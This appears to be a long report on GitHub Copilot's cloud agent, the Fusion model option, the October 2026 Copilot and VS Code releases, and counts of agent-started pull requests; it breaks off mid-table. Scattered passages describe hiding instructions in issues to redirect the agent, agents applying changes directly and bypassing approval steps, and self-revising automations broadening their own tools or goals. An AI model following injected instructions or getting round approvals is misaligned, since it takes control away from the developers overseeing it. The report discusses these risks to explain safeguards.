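The cloud agent, which GitHub still called the "coding agent" in February 2026, works while the programmer does something else. GitHub Actions creates a new environment for each session and deletes it afterwards. The customer pays for both Actions minutes and AI credits.

According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, each task is limited to one repository, one branch and at most one pull request, and a session stops after 59 minutes even if the agent hasn't finished. On github.com, the agent can research a problem or draft a plan before anyone asks for a pull request, but when it is used from Slack, Jira or similar tools, it can only open a pull request directly.

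Since nobody may be watching the agent work, GitHub restricts what it can reach. A firewall blocks connections to unauthorized addresses, which makes it harder for the agent to leak code. The agent can't push to the project's main branch, and it can use only the passwords and keys that someone has set aside for it. It takes instructions only from people with permission to change the repository. It also filters out invisible characters, which an outsider could use to hide an instruction in an issue that looks harmless to human readers.

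Help Net Security reported from Microsoft's Build conference that the cloud agent asks permission before each "write action" by default. The term probably refers to actions like filing issues and replying to reviewers, which the same article lists among the agent's abilities. GitHub's documentation describes the agent editing and pushing code without asking.

These protections have at least one gap. Administrators can tell Copilot to ignore certain files, such as ones with sensitive business rules. The CLI and the Copilot app have applied this setting since early September, but the cloud agent does not, according to GitHub's overview, so it can read and change those files.

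### Keeping parallel sessions apart

Two agents working in the same folder would interfere with each other. If one is fixing the shipping rule while another rewrites the checkout page, the first may run its tests on a half-finished page, then try to repair errors it didn't cause.

The Copilot app avoids this by giving each session its own *git worktree*. Git is the program that records the changes in a repository, and a worktree is an extra folder with its own branch and its own copy of the files, linked to the same history. The app creates and cleans up these folders. The user can see all active sessions on one screen, along with open issues and pull requests. The app also has *canvases*, shared work surfaces where the user can, for example, view an agent's plan and reorder or correct it while the agent works.

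Worktrees separate the agents' files but little else. Two sessions on one laptop may still use the same test database, and one could delete records that the other needs. They can also change the same line in different ways, which someone must reconcile before merging both sets of changes.

For stronger separation, the app can run a session in a *cloud sandbox*, an isolated environment on a remote computer, so a mistaken command there can't delete files on the user's laptop. But a sandbox doesn't prevent conflicting edits either, because both sessions' changes eventually go into the same project.

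### Building the agent into other software

The Copilot SDK is a library that lets developers put GitHub's agent into their own programs. GitHub released it in full at Build for six groups of programming languages, including Python and Java. The SDK passes requests from the developer's program to Copilot CLI, which calls the model, runs the tools and sends the results back.

The web shop could use it in a support tool. When a customer complains about a shipping charge, the agent would look up the rule in the code and draft an explanation for the support staff. The developers could also block any file edits with a *hook*, a piece of their own code that runs before or after each tool call.

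The Copilot app uses the CLI and the SDK as its foundation, so an improvement to the shared harness can reach all three.

### What became of Agent HQ

In October 2025, GitHub announced Agent HQ, which was meant to bring agents from five other companies to its site. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex have since become available there. In April, GitHub (2026) let users choose which model each of these agents runs on github.com, with three OpenAI models available for Codex. Both agents are included in existing Copilot subscriptions. At a company, an administrator must allow them, and the owner of each repository must turn them on.

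The name Agent HQ seems to have fallen out of use. GitHub's index of Copilot concepts from shortly before the 2026 conference has entries for OpenAI Codex, Anthropic Claude and "third-party coding agents", but none for Agent HQ, Google, Cognition or xAI. The general entry could still cover those three companies' agents, so the index doesn't prove that they never became available.

The index also lists "agent apps", which partners build for GitHub. The nine partners named at Build include PagerDuty, which alerts engineers when a service fails, and Sonar, which checks code quality. Users can assign an issue to one of these agents as they would to Copilot. GitHub has therefore opened its site to specialized agents as well as to its competitors.

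### Fusion is a choice in the model menu

When someone starts a task on github.com, one menu lists agents and another lists models. Claude can appear in both. Choosing Claude as the agent assigns the task to Anthropic's agent, while choosing Claude Opus 5.5 as the model keeps Copilot's agent and runs it on that model.

Users select Fusion from the model menu, although it isn't a model. Selecting it doesn't change the agent, its tools or its permissions.

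HydraFusion also started in the CLI. On September 30 it reached VS Code and the Copilot app, where it "appears in the model picker". JetBrains editors got the Copilot harness in full in early September and Fusion in October. A common harness probably made it easier to bring Fusion to several programs at once, though GitHub hasn't given this as the reason.

Fusion affects the steps of the job as well as the choice of model, because in its critique workflow the harness has to run a second model without tools and pass its objections back to the first. Fusion doesn't give the agent any new access to the customer's files.

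### One issue from assignment to merge

Suppose a complaint about the web shop's shipping charge becomes an *issue*, a written report of a problem in the repository. A programmer picks Copilot from the issue's list of possible assignees. According to GitHub's instructions for the cloud agent, she can also add guidance at this point and choose the repository, starting branch, agent and model.

Copilot then receives the issue's title, description and existing comments, along with her guidance. It doesn't receive comments that people add to the issue later, so if the colleague who knows about the mobile app posts his warning there after the assignment, the agent will work without it. He has to comment on the pull request instead. If the app's code is in a separate repository, the programmer needs to assign a second task, because the agent can change only one repository at a time.

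The agent decides which files to search, how to correct the rule, what the test should check and when the job is done. As it works, it also scans its new code for security flaws and accidentally included passwords, and tries to fix what it finds.

If the session used Fusion, Fusion would determine which model reads the issue and, at High or Max, whether another model judges or reviews the draft. It would not control which repository the agent can change or whether the fix goes into the shop.

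Those decisions stay with people. Copilot opens a pull request and asks the programmer for a review. By default, the project's automated checks don't run until someone with permission to change the repository approves them. These checks can have access to passwords, and a malicious or mistaken change could make a check reveal them. Teams can turn off the approval step, which saves time but removes the safeguard.

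If the programmer wants a correction, she can mention @copilot in a comment. Copilot goes back to work with the model it used for the original pull request, unless she picks another.

The commits name Copilot as the author and the programmer as co-author, and each has a permanent link to the session log. For work by the cloud agent, this gives a company part of what it would need to trace code back to a model. How much it helps depends on whether the log records every model that worked on the change.

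### Whether the cloud agent can use Fusion

GitHub's announcements don't make clear whether the cloud agent can use Fusion. The agent gained automatic model selection in May, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent supports auto model selection* (2026), and Fusion later took over that feature's role in other parts of Copilot. But GitHub's October launch note doesn't list the cloud agent among the places where Fusion works.

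On November 17, GitHub added Fusion to github.com, where people assign issues to the cloud agent. GitHub's note doesn't mention the cloud agent, and its screenshot shows the Copilot chat page. The cloud agent may have had Fusion since then, but Fusion's appearance in a menu on the same website doesn't confirm it.

GitHub's instructions for changing the cloud agent's model are much too old to cover Fusion, since their list of models ends with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex. According to those instructions, the cloud agent uses auto when a user starts a task from a place with no model menu. If GitHub has replaced auto with Fusion there too, some people are using Fusion without having selected it.

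A programmer who wants to use Fusion for the shipping bug can open the issue in the Copilot app and select Fusion there. That session can also end in a pull request.

### Many makers' models or one

Anthropic builds Claude Code around its own models, and OpenAI does the same with Codex. Cursor, an AI code editor from Anysphere, is closer to Copilot because it offers models from several companies. It has also had its own coding model since October 2025.

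A company that makes both the model and the harness can train the model to use that harness's tools, and can fix a problem in whichever of the two is easier to change. GitHub can work this closely only on models from its parent company, Microsoft. Its harness also has to work with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and, since August, with Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot (GitHub, 2026).

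This advantage is hard to find in test results. When GitHub ran Claude models in Copilot CLI and in Claude Code, they solved about as many tasks in one as in the other, though GitHub has an interest in that result. Franzen reported in October that Claude Code led Fusion on FrontierCode, but this isn't clear evidence of the advantage, because the two systems used different models as well as different harnesses.

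Models from a single maker are also more predictable, because a team learns which instructions they follow and where they tend to go wrong. With Fusion, the team's written instructions have to work for whichever model gets the task. A company that uses only Claude Code also has fewer AI providers to approve, although a Copilot administrator can get a similar result by blocking the other providers.

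The best argument for offering a wide choice of models is that a much cheaper one from another company may do the job just as well. Thornton copied these results from GitHub's benchmark dashboard on November 3. All come from the DeepSWE benchmark, run in Copilot's harness.

| Choice in the menu | Average cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol at medium effort | $0.54 | 74.3% |
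| Fusion Standard | $0.61 | 69.2% |
| Fusion High | $0.87 | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 at extra-high effort | $4.92 | 74.5% |
| Fusion Max | $4.97 | 78.1% |

Opus costs nine times as much as Sol for practically the same score. A Copilot customer can switch between them in the menu and keep the same tools, budgets and permissions. A Claude Code customer who wanted Sol would normally have to move to another agent.

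In the table, Sol alone solved more tasks than Fusion Standard and cost less. Fusion High beat Sol by 1.1 points, about one of the 113 tasks, but cost 61% more. Thornton cautions that such small differences don't establish a winner and recommends testing a fixed model alongside High. DeepSWE is also harder than the everyday work GitHub designed Standard for. Even so, on this benchmark a customer would have gained more from having Sol in the menu than from letting Fusion choose.

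But a customer has to know that Sol is the best value this month, and by November 17 Copilot already offered GPT-6.2 Sol. Few teams will test every new model, and GitHub presents Fusion as a way to avoid that work. Fusion's 30% discount also narrowed the price difference, but according to Thornton, GitHub's guidance listed November 30 as the discount's end date.

GitHub's approach depends on companies that compete with it. Anthropic and OpenAI supply the models identified in Fusion's pool at launch, and both sell agents to the same programmers. So far they have had reason to cooperate, because they earn revenue from every Copilot task that uses their models. Copilot got Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, the day Anthropic released it. A supplier could still hold back its best model, a risk that Claude Code and Codex don't face with their own makers' models. If that happened, GitHub could offer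 other companies' models instead.

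## The Copilot and VS Code releases of October 28

Apart from Fusion, most of what GitHub and Microsoft released on October 28 is for jobs too long or too large for one agent in one window. LeMagIT's *GitHub Copilot s’insère plus profondément dans la chaîne de livraison logicielle* (2026) described the releases as partly a necessary effort to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and partly a bet on how GitHub supervises agents and equips them with proven tools.

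The products were at different stages. The table shows their status according to the companies' release notes of October 28 and November 4, except for the learning automations and Foundry, whose status comes from Constantin.

| What a developer can do | Status |
|---|---|
| Give agents in several repositories one goal (Copilot Projects) | Public preview |
| Open one cloud session from several programs | Available on paid plans, but "experimental" in VS Code's November notes |
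| Create cloud automations in VS Code | Preview |
| Have automations learn from their results | Announced as available |
| Use Copilot's agent system in Microsoft Foundry | Announced as available |
| Let a model approve low-risk actions (assisted permissions) | Generally available |
| Compare several models on the same task | Preview |
| Let an agent operate desktop programs (computer use) | Public preview |
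| Run agents inside GitHub Actions (Agentic Workflows) | Generally available |

### One goal for several repositories

Copilot Projects, a new part of the Copilot app, lets a programmer assign one task across several repositories, whereas the cloud agent requires a separate task for each. She describes the goal, adds the repositories and any other useful context, such as a Slack thread or meeting notes, and chooses the models and tools. Copilot then runs "as many agents as the work needs" and returns pull requests or other results for her to review, according to GitHub's release note for the app (2026). For a job in a single repository, she can still start an ordinary session.

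The shared context should prevent some conflicts. If she writes in her notes that the $50 limit applies before tax, every agent can follow that rule. GitHub doesn't explain in its note how the agents exchange information, so it's less clear what happens when one makes a decision halfway through that affects the others.

Letting Copilot choose the number of agents also makes the bill harder to predict. The 50-call job in the earlier example costs 118 credits with Claude Opus 5.5, so three such jobs would cost 354, about 5% of a month's credits on the Pro+ plan. Any work Copilot does to coordinate them would use additional credits.

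### How a session moves between devices

Session continuity lets a programmer start a job in VS Code, check it on her phone and finish it on the web. The session stays on GitHub's servers, and each program connects to it.

Microsoft made this possible by separating the agent from the editor. An agent session used to stop when the user closed the program. Now a separate process, the Agent Host, manages sessions and gives them access to files, terminals, models and harnesses. Programs communicate with it through the Agent Host Protocol. Microsoft's *VS Code Wrapped* (2026) compares this protocol to the Language Server Protocol, an older standard that lets many editors use the same software for features like code completion. The new protocol reached version 1.0 in October and is open, so other companies can write programs that connect to the same live sessions.

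Where the agent works determines what the user can switch off. A cloud session continues after she closes her laptop, and she can open it in VS Code, the Copilot app, GitHub Mobile, Copilot CLI or on github.com. She can also continue a session that she began in a direct message on Slack or Microsoft Teams. If the agent works on her own computer, she can close the VS Code window and control the session from her phone, but GitHub (2026) cautioned in its VS Code release note that the computer has to stay on. The same applies to a second computer that she uses only for agents.

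Cloud sessions also have a separate workspace. If she has partly corrected the shipping rule on her laptop but hasn't committed the change, the cloud agent won't receive it automatically and may start again from the old code.

### VS Code 1.144 and the Copilot harness

Microsoft released VS Code 1.144 for the conference. It publishes a new version every week, and its *VS Code Blog* had reached 1.148 by November 25. Some of what the company celebrated at Universe was therefore already in use, such as canvases, which arrived in version 1.142.

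VS Code and Copilot are separate products that increasingly share the same agent. VS Code used to have its own harness, Local. Microsoft combined Local with Copilot CLI's harness to make the Copilot harness, which new VS Code sessions use by default. According to Microsoft's release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes*, the same harness also runs Copilot's code review, the Copilot app and cloud sessions. A team can write its instructions for the agent once and use them in all these places.

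Users can still choose the Claude or Codex harness instead. They manage all their sessions in the *Agents window*, which Microsoft says grew out of its work on Agent HQ in VS Code. Since November 4, a preview feature has also let them combine harnesses within a session, for instance to have Claude review a plan that Copilot wrote.

In the November 4 version, Microsoft removed three tools from Local, including the one for installing extensions. It also published a guide to moving to the new harness and asked users to report anything that prevents their organization from leaving Local.

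VS Code lists an agent's edits in a *working set*, where the user can keep or undo each one. The list leaves out changes the agent makes through terminal commands. If an agent corrects 30 files by running a script, the list could be empty, and a user who checked only the list would miss those changes.

According to the October notes, Fusion's High and Max levels are also available only on the Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans, so Free and Pro subscribers get only Standard.

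### Permissions, comparisons and desktop programs

Assisted permissions let an agent interrupt its user less often. An AI model assesses each tool call and approves the ones it rates as low-risk. The user decides on the rest, including any whose risk the model can't determine.

Fewer requests should mean that people read each one more carefully. However, actions that look harmless can be dangerous. Running a project's tests is routine, but a test script that the agent has just rewritten could empty a database. Microsoft's notes don't include an error rate for the assessment.

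The model comparison feature gives the same prompt to several models and shows their results side by side. A *judge* model can recommend one, and an option called Synthesize combines ideas from the others. The user pays for every attempt, so the example job would cost 255 credits with Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together, compared with 59 for Sonnet alone, and the judge would add to that. This is wasteful for everyday work, but a team could compare models on 20 typical tasks and then use the cheapest one that does well.

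Computer use lets Copilot read the screen, click buttons and enter text in desktop programs. This is useful for software that an agent can't operate any other way, such as an old expense program. The feature is off until the user enables it, and Copilot asks for approval before it takes control of a program. GitHub's note doesn't mention further approvals for individual clicks. A company can disable the feature for all its employees.

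### The same agent system in Microsoft Foundry

Developers outside GitHub can also build on the system that runs Copilot's agents. Nadella announced that it is now in Foundry, which Constantin describes as Microsoft's managed service for building long-running agents.

The Copilot SDK already lets a developer put the agent into other software, but the developer has to keep that software running. With a managed service, Microsoft would do much of that work. The web shop could use the service for an agent that asks a courier about a lost package, waits two days for the reply and then writes to the customer. Constantin's article doesn't give a price or specify whether the Foundry version is a preview.

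### Automations that learn

An automation starts an agent without anyone having to ask each time. According to GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), a user sets one up by writing a prompt and choosing a trigger, a model and the tools the agent may use. In June, the trigger could be a schedule, a new issue, or a new or updated pull request. In August, GitHub (2026) added comments as a trigger, so a comment containing a particular phrase on a pull request can start an agent that updates the documentation.

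With the October release, users can create these automations in VS Code and filter them more precisely, for example to respond only when someone assigns them an issue with a certain label. Teams can also share an automation, which then acts as Copilot and is visible to everyone with access to the repository.

Under the June rules, the person who created an automation paid for its tokens, whether or not anyone read the results. An automation scheduled to run every hour, using 59 credits each time, would cost about $425 a month.

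At Universe, GitHub added automations that, in Constantin's words, "learn from their results and propose changes for developers to approve". It is unclear from her article whether they propose changes to the project's code or to themselves. Automations could already open pull requests with code changes, so the ability to propose changes to themselves would be more significant.

An automation that can revise itself would most likely change the settings its creator chose. A new prompt would change what the agent tries to do, and a broader trigger would make it run more often and cost more. Adding a tool calls for the most caution, because it could allow an agent that only labels issues to change code.

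A harmful revision can also look sensible. Suppose an automation at the shop marks complaints about shipping charges as urgent, and the staff often remove the label because they have already called the customer. The automation could infer that these complaints aren't urgent and propose to stop labeling them. A developer who checked the proposal against the past month's issues would find that it matched what the staff had done. The next time the shipping rule broke, the complaints would not be marked as urgent.

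### What stops a bad change

GitHub advertises the developer's approval as the safeguard. It works well only if the developer understands the proposal and the agent can't bypass the approval step.

An earlier feature shows why the second condition matters. In July, GitHub (2026) introduced approvals for automations that edit issues. Administrators can set a confidence threshold, and changes below it wait for review. GitHub called these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can apply a change directly instead of suggesting it. GitHub may enforce approvals more strictly for learning automations, but Constantin doesn't describe how those approvals work.

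Limiting the agent's tools is safer than relying on approvals. If an automation can only add labels and can't give itself more tools, it can't break the shop's shipping code, whatever it has learned.

GitHub's open-source project Agentic Workflows offers another way to set limits. Rojas (2026) reported in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub made it generally available on October 28 for the Free, Team and Enterprise plans. Developers write a task in plain English in a text file, and the software converts the file into a GitHub Actions workflow. Because the instructions are in a file, a team can review changes to them in a pull request and restore an earlier version if a change causes problems.

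By default, the agent in such a workflow can only read. A separate job with its own limited permissions makes any changes. If someone hides a malicious instruction in an issue, the agent may follow it, but it can't write to the project directly. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections don't cover custom jobs or workflows in which a developer has given the agent direct write permission.

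In VS Code, the Copilot harness now also uses Copilot Memory, which stores facts about a repository as people work. It saves these facts without waiting for approval and shares them with others who have access to the repository. If an agent wrongly records that free shipping starts above $50, the mistake could carry over into a colleague's session. Users can review and delete these memories, but someone has to notice the error first.

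### A change in three repositories

To prevent the shipping bug from returning, the shop decides to keep the rule only in a pricing service. The website and the mobile app will both query that service to check whether an order ships free. The job affects three repositories.

The programmer creates a project in the Copilot app. She adds the repositories and the Slack thread with customers' complaints, then describes the goal. Copilot starts a session for each repository. We assume all three sessions run in the cloud.

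On the train home, she opens the pricing session on her phone. The agent has asked whether the $50 includes tax. She answers, and the agent continues working while her laptop is closed.

By evening there are three pull requests. The automated checks are still waiting for her approval, because GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). She reads the changes and approves the checks in each repository. Then she comments on the pricing pull request to start an automation that updates the documentation. The automation pushes another commit, so she probably has to approve the checks there again.

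| Step | Does a person have to approve it? |
|---|---|
| Connect Slack to Copilot | Yes, once, and some companies also require an administrator's approval |
| Take a risky action during a session | Usually, unless the user has given permission in advance |
| Run the checks on three pull requests | Yes, in each repository, unless an administrator has turned this off |
| Start the documentation automation | No, her comment is enough |
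| Run the checks on the new commit | Probably, under the same rule |
| Merge the three pull requests | Depends on each repository's rules |

She also has to release the changes in the right order. If the website's change goes live first, the site will send the pricing service a request that the service can't handle yet, and customers may be unable to check out. GitHub's note on Projects doesn't describe a way to coordinate the merges.

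Copilot can also take over some of the last steps before a merge. According to GitHub's release summaries, Agent Merge fixes failed checks and conflicts with other changes, and Copilot's code review can now approve a pull request that is ready to merge. A team that requires one approval before each merge needs to know whether Copilot's approval counts. If it does, and an administrator has also turned off the approval for checks, the three changes could become ready to merge before anyone has read the code.

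### Early experience

Few users have published accounts so far. The most detailed is by Anton Sizikov, a blogger who switched to the Copilot app before Universe. In *Dynamic Workflows*, Sizikov (2026) called the switch the biggest change in his tools in nine months, although the idea of software that coordinates agents hadn't impressed him in January. He wrote on October 3, so his praise doesn't cover Projects or the learning automations.

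He also identified a problem that may affect Projects. When agents coordinate their own work, they may do it differently each time, and a team has no good way to save and share a method that worked. He found that agents follow instructions well, but "they still occasionally fail." He preferred *dynamic workflows*, a feature GitHub had added to the app and the command line two days earlier. A developer sets the order of the steps in code, and the agents handle only the parts that need judgment. For the shop, such a workflow could require the pricing service to be ready before any agent starts on the website.

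VS Code's November 4 version fixed problems that companies had with the new tools. When an organization turned off the Claude or Codex agent, people who had last used it could open a new chat but not type in it. A more serious fault involved MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Companies can restrict their employees to MCP servers from an approved registry. If VS Code failed to refresh that policy, perhaps because of a brief network error, it dropped the restriction until the next successful refresh. VS Code now keeps the last known policy instead, according to Releasebot's copy of the release notes.

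## What it means that agents start 40% of pull requests

In September 2026, coding agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, up from 17% in March. That was 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March. The statistic made headlines alongside Fusion. If the web shop's programmer had moved the shipping rule that month, each of her three pull requests would have counted toward it.

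### How GitHub can tell that an agent wrote the draft

An agent's code looks much like a person's, so anyone counting agents' pull requests has to look for traces outside the code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), a study of 539 repositories, relied on simple ones. Branch names from OpenAI's Codex start with "codex/", and those from Copilot and Cursor have similar prefixes. Devin opens pull requests from its own account. For Claude Code, the researchers searched the pull request description for a line naming Claude as co-author.

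The number of agent commits a search finds depends heavily on which traces it looks for. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched data on more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace: an agent's own account, a signature in the commit message, a tag after the author's name, and a configuration file. In data up to the fall of 2025, searching for Claude Code's account alone found 28,154 commits, or 3.3% of the 850,157 found by searching for signatures as well.

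The articles by Rojas and EconoTimes that summarize Octoverse don't list the traces GitHub uses to identify agents' work. GitHub has an advantage over outsiders because it runs Copilot's cloud agent and hosts the private repositories. But if an agent works on a programmer's laptop, leaves no signature and pushes under her name, GitHub probably can't distinguish its work from hers.

That is why GitHub calls detected use a minimum. Amplifying, which publishes an index of coding agents, tracks 34 of them. It finds no public trace of 12, including Windsurf and Google's Gemini CLI, according to its *Methodology*. Teams can also turn off agents' signatures.

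A count can also be too high if it mistakes people's work for an agent's. In *Agentic Much?*, a study of 128,018 established projects, Robbes and colleagues checked their detection by hand and found false positives of 0.25% to 2%, depending on the kind of trace. If 2% of GitHub's count were false positives, correcting for them would remove about 2 million of the 110 million, but including undetected agents would probably add far more.

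The count almost certainly covers private repositories. EconoTimes reports that Octoverse's totals "generally" include them, which leaves room for exceptions, but this count is too large to come from public repositories alone. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* lists about 207,000 public pull requests marked as Claude Code's on October 31, or 19.8% of all public pull requests. That implies about 1 million public pull requests that day, or some 30 million a month. The estimate is rough, and October 31 was a Saturday, when people may do less, but even twice that total would be far below the 110 million pull requests started by agents.

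### Hard cases

GitHub's definition depends on who wrote the first draft, so a pull request can count even if none of the agent's code survives.

| Case | Does it fit the definition? | Does GitHub probably count it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person rewrites an agent's draft | Yes | Yes, if the draft left a trace |
| An agent finishes a person's draft | No | Perhaps by mistake, if the agent signs a later commit |
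| A person pushes an agent's code under her own name | Yes | Only if a signature or other trace remains |
| A bot updates a dependency | No | Probably not |

If Copilot's cloud agent corrects the shipping rule on the website, and the programmer then deletes its work and writes a pricing service in the same pull request, an agent started the pull request but she wrote everything in it. If she corrects the rule herself and then asks an agent for 20 tests, a person started the pull request but the agent wrote most of the new code. Counting who started each pull request overstates the agent's share of the work in the first case and understates it in the second, and nobody has published how common either case is. Agents therefore started at least 40% of the drafts, but their share of the final work could be higher or lower than that.

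When code is pushed under a person's name, whether an agent's work can be detected depends on that person's tools and settings. The coding agent Aider can add "(aider)" to the author's name, which makes its commits easy to find, but other agents leave no trace. Some traces also disappear later, because many teams combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, and Amplifying warns that this removes the agent's signature. This affects researchers who search finished projects more than GitHub, which can check a pull request when it opens.

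The best-known dependency bot is GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes newer versions of the outside code a project uses. It followed fixed rules years before coding agents existed. Khosravani and Mockus didn't count it as an agent and used it to check their method. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) also separates bots from agents and people. GitHub's wording suggests GitHub does too, though the press accounts don't mention Dependabot. If GitHub does separate them, the pull requests with no detected agent include many that no person wrote.

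### The arithmetic of March and September

By GitHub's figures, agents started 110 million pull requests in September, more than 40% of the total, so the total was less than 275 million. In March, agents started about a sixth as many, or 18 million. That was 17% of March's total, which was therefore about 108 million.

| | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Started by a detected agent | About 18 million | 110 million |
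| No detected agent | About 90 million | Less than 165 million |
| All pull requests | About 108 million | Less than 275 million |

Two reports from the spring fit these estimates. Claw Times (2026), relaying an article in The Information, reported more than 17 million pull requests from agents in March. *Ninety Million Pull Requests*, by basilsworkshop, says that GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, gave a figure of 90 million merged pull requests a month. That figure is plausible if people and agents together were opening about 108 million a month.

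The number of pull requests with no detected agent almost certainly rose too. If it had stayed at 90 million, the agents' share in September would have been 55%, which GitHub is unlikely to have described as "more than 40%". If the share was 45%, there were 134 million pull requests with no detected agent, an increase of about half. The largest increase the figures allow is 83%.

The total number of pull requests grew by at most 167 million, and agent-started pull requests account for 92 million of that growth. So agents didn't simply take over pull requests that people would otherwise have opened.

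But the figures can't show that people wrote more code by hand. The group with no detected agent also includes pull requests from hidden agents and dependency bots, and code that programmers copied from a chat window. Hidden agents could even explain the entire increase. If GitHub missed no agent-started pull requests in March, it would have had to miss 75 million in September, about two for every three it found. That would be a large error, but Khosravani and Mockus's 3.3% shows how badly a weak method can fail.

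The rise from 17% to 40% is also less certain than the 40% itself. If a popular agent had begun signing its work in June, GitHub's count would have jumped even if nobody used the agent more. Better detection would also inflate the rise, unless GitHub applied it to the March data too. The press accounts don't report whether it did.

### The other totals in Octoverse

GitHub reported records for 2026 in several kinds of activity:

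| | Year to September 30, 2026 | Earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes | 17.9 billion | Fewer in 2024 and 2025 combined |
| Commits | 34.3 billion | 12.9 billion a year earlier |
| Merged pull requests | 1.3 billion | 402 million two years earlier |
| Contributions to public open-source projects | 2.5 billion | Less than half as many a year earlier |

Most of the increase came toward the end of the year. GitHub's engineering team counted 7.38 billion commits in September, according to EconoTimes. That is more than five times as many as in September 2025 and over a fifth of the year's total.

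Comparing these totals with GitHub's older announcements is misleading. According to Claw Times, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, wrote in the spring that there had been 1 billion commits in 2025. Measured against that figure, 34.3 billion would be a 34-fold increase, but Octoverse's own comparison gives a 2.7-fold increase. The periods differ by only three months, so GitHub must have counted commits differently. The push totals have the same problem. GitHub's account of 2025 had 986 million pushes, but for the new report GitHub recalculated the 2024 and 2025 figures with matching definitions.

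### What the 40% doesn't measure

The 40% figure is the share of pull requests that agents start, not the share of code they write. A pull request that corrects a single character counts the same as one that adds 10,000 lines. According to Rojas, about 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. Agents' changes don't seem to be unusually small, then, though these percentages are based on the number of files changed rather than the number of lines.

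Most code may not go through a pull request. In September, there were 7.38 billion commits and fewer than 275 million pull requests, or more than 26 commits per pull request. Amplifying finds that Copilot's agent averages about two commits per pull request and Google's agent Jules about 3.4. People's pull requests may contain more, but probably far fewer than 26. Many of the other commits come from people and agents that push directly to a project, as programmers who work alone often do. Agents' share of the code pushed this way could be well above or below 40%.

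Nor is it their share of accepted changes. The 40% refers to pull requests when they start, and the owners of a project may reject them. If owners merged 60% of agents' pull requests and 80% of the others, agents would account for 40% of what people proposed but only a third of what they accepted. (Both rates are invented.)

A person assigned each task or set up the automation that assigned it, so the 40% figure isn't the share of work done without people. It also counts a draft that a programmer spent all afternoon correcting the same as one that nobody read.

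The 40% includes pull requests started by other companies' agents as well as Copilot's. In public repositories, Copilot's agent accounts for very few of the agent-started pull requests that outsiders can detect.

### What outsiders find

Amplifying has the independent count closest to GitHub's. It repeatedly takes the 1,000 most recent public pull requests, checks each for a mark left by an agent, and combines seven days of samples. In the week to October 31, 21% had a mark, and in another snapshot 32.5% did.

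Random sampling error can't explain such a large difference, because even one sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 points. But at a million pull requests a day, the 1,000 most recent cover only about a minute and a half, so a single script that opens hundreds of pull requests could dominate a sample. Agents' share may also vary with the time of day. Using a week of samples reduces these problems, but a burst that lasts several days would still affect the result. Two snapshots aren't enough to conclude that agents' share is rising or falling.

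Other counts are lower. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* found that AI bots opened about 10% of pull requests by late 2025, but it counts only those opened from bots' own accounts. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that agents co-authored 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026, across a million repositories that AI World considers critical.

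*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) counted commits in 5,682 repositories behind the software packages that other projects depend on most. The share of commits with a declared AI contribution rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. For the first half of 2026, Nesbitt found a share of 4.13%, whereas the analyst firm RedMonk had found less than 1%. RedMonk looked for two kinds of declaration in 15 large projects, while Nesbitt looked for four kinds in a much broader set.

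In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and colleagues estimated that 22% to 29% of established projects had adopted a coding agent by February 2026. The lower figure includes only projects with traces of agent use, and the higher one adds an estimate of users who leave none. A follow-up by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, repeated the analysis in April and compared the results with those for projects less than eight months old.

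| Count | What it measures | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Pull requests that an agent started | More than 40%, September 2026 |
| Amplifying | Public pull requests with an agent's mark | 21%, October 2026 |
| AI World | Pull requests with an agent as co-author, in critical projects | 10%, May 2026 |
| Nesbitt | Commits with declared AI involvement, in critical packages | 5.3%, July 2026 |
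| Robbes and colleagues | Established projects with any use of agents | 26% to 33%, April 2026 |
| Robbes and colleagues | New projects with any use of agents | 72% to 76%, April 2026 |

These results can all be true because they measure different things at different times. Robbes and colleagues count any project with at least one agent-written commit, even if people wrote the other thousand. Agents' share of pull requests can also more than double in six months, so a result from May is weak evidence about September.

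How much a project uses agents depends heavily on the kind of project. Nesbitt and AI World studied software that many others rely on, where maintainers have good reason to be careful. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), which covers 25,264 agent pull requests in 2,361 repositories, found agents most active in projects with one to five contributors. Large projects used them more selectively, and a small group of projects produced much of the activity. The new projects studied by Robbes and colleagues are at the opposite extreme from widely used software, and many are tools for AI agents, built by people especially likely to use agents.

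Private repositories are probably the main reason for the gap between GitHub's and Amplifying's figures. If agents started 21% of about 30 million public pull requests a month, that is about 6 million. The other 104 million agent pull requests in GitHub's count would then come from private repositories, where agents' share would be about 42%. GitHub may detect more agents in public repositories than Amplifying does, which would change the split somewhat. But on any reasonable assumption, the 40% mostly describes private work, which outsiders can't check.

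There is also direct evidence that the public counts miss agents. In 27% of the new projects where Robbes and colleagues found an agent's files, they could not attribute any commit to an agent. Some programmers may have added the files without using an agent, but it's more likely that many used agents and left no signature.

### Which agents start the most pull requests

The press accounts of Octoverse don't divide the 110 million among agents. Amplifying does this for public pull requests. Its latest weekly figures, from late October, are:

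| Agent | Pull requests in a week | Share of the six |
|---|---|---|
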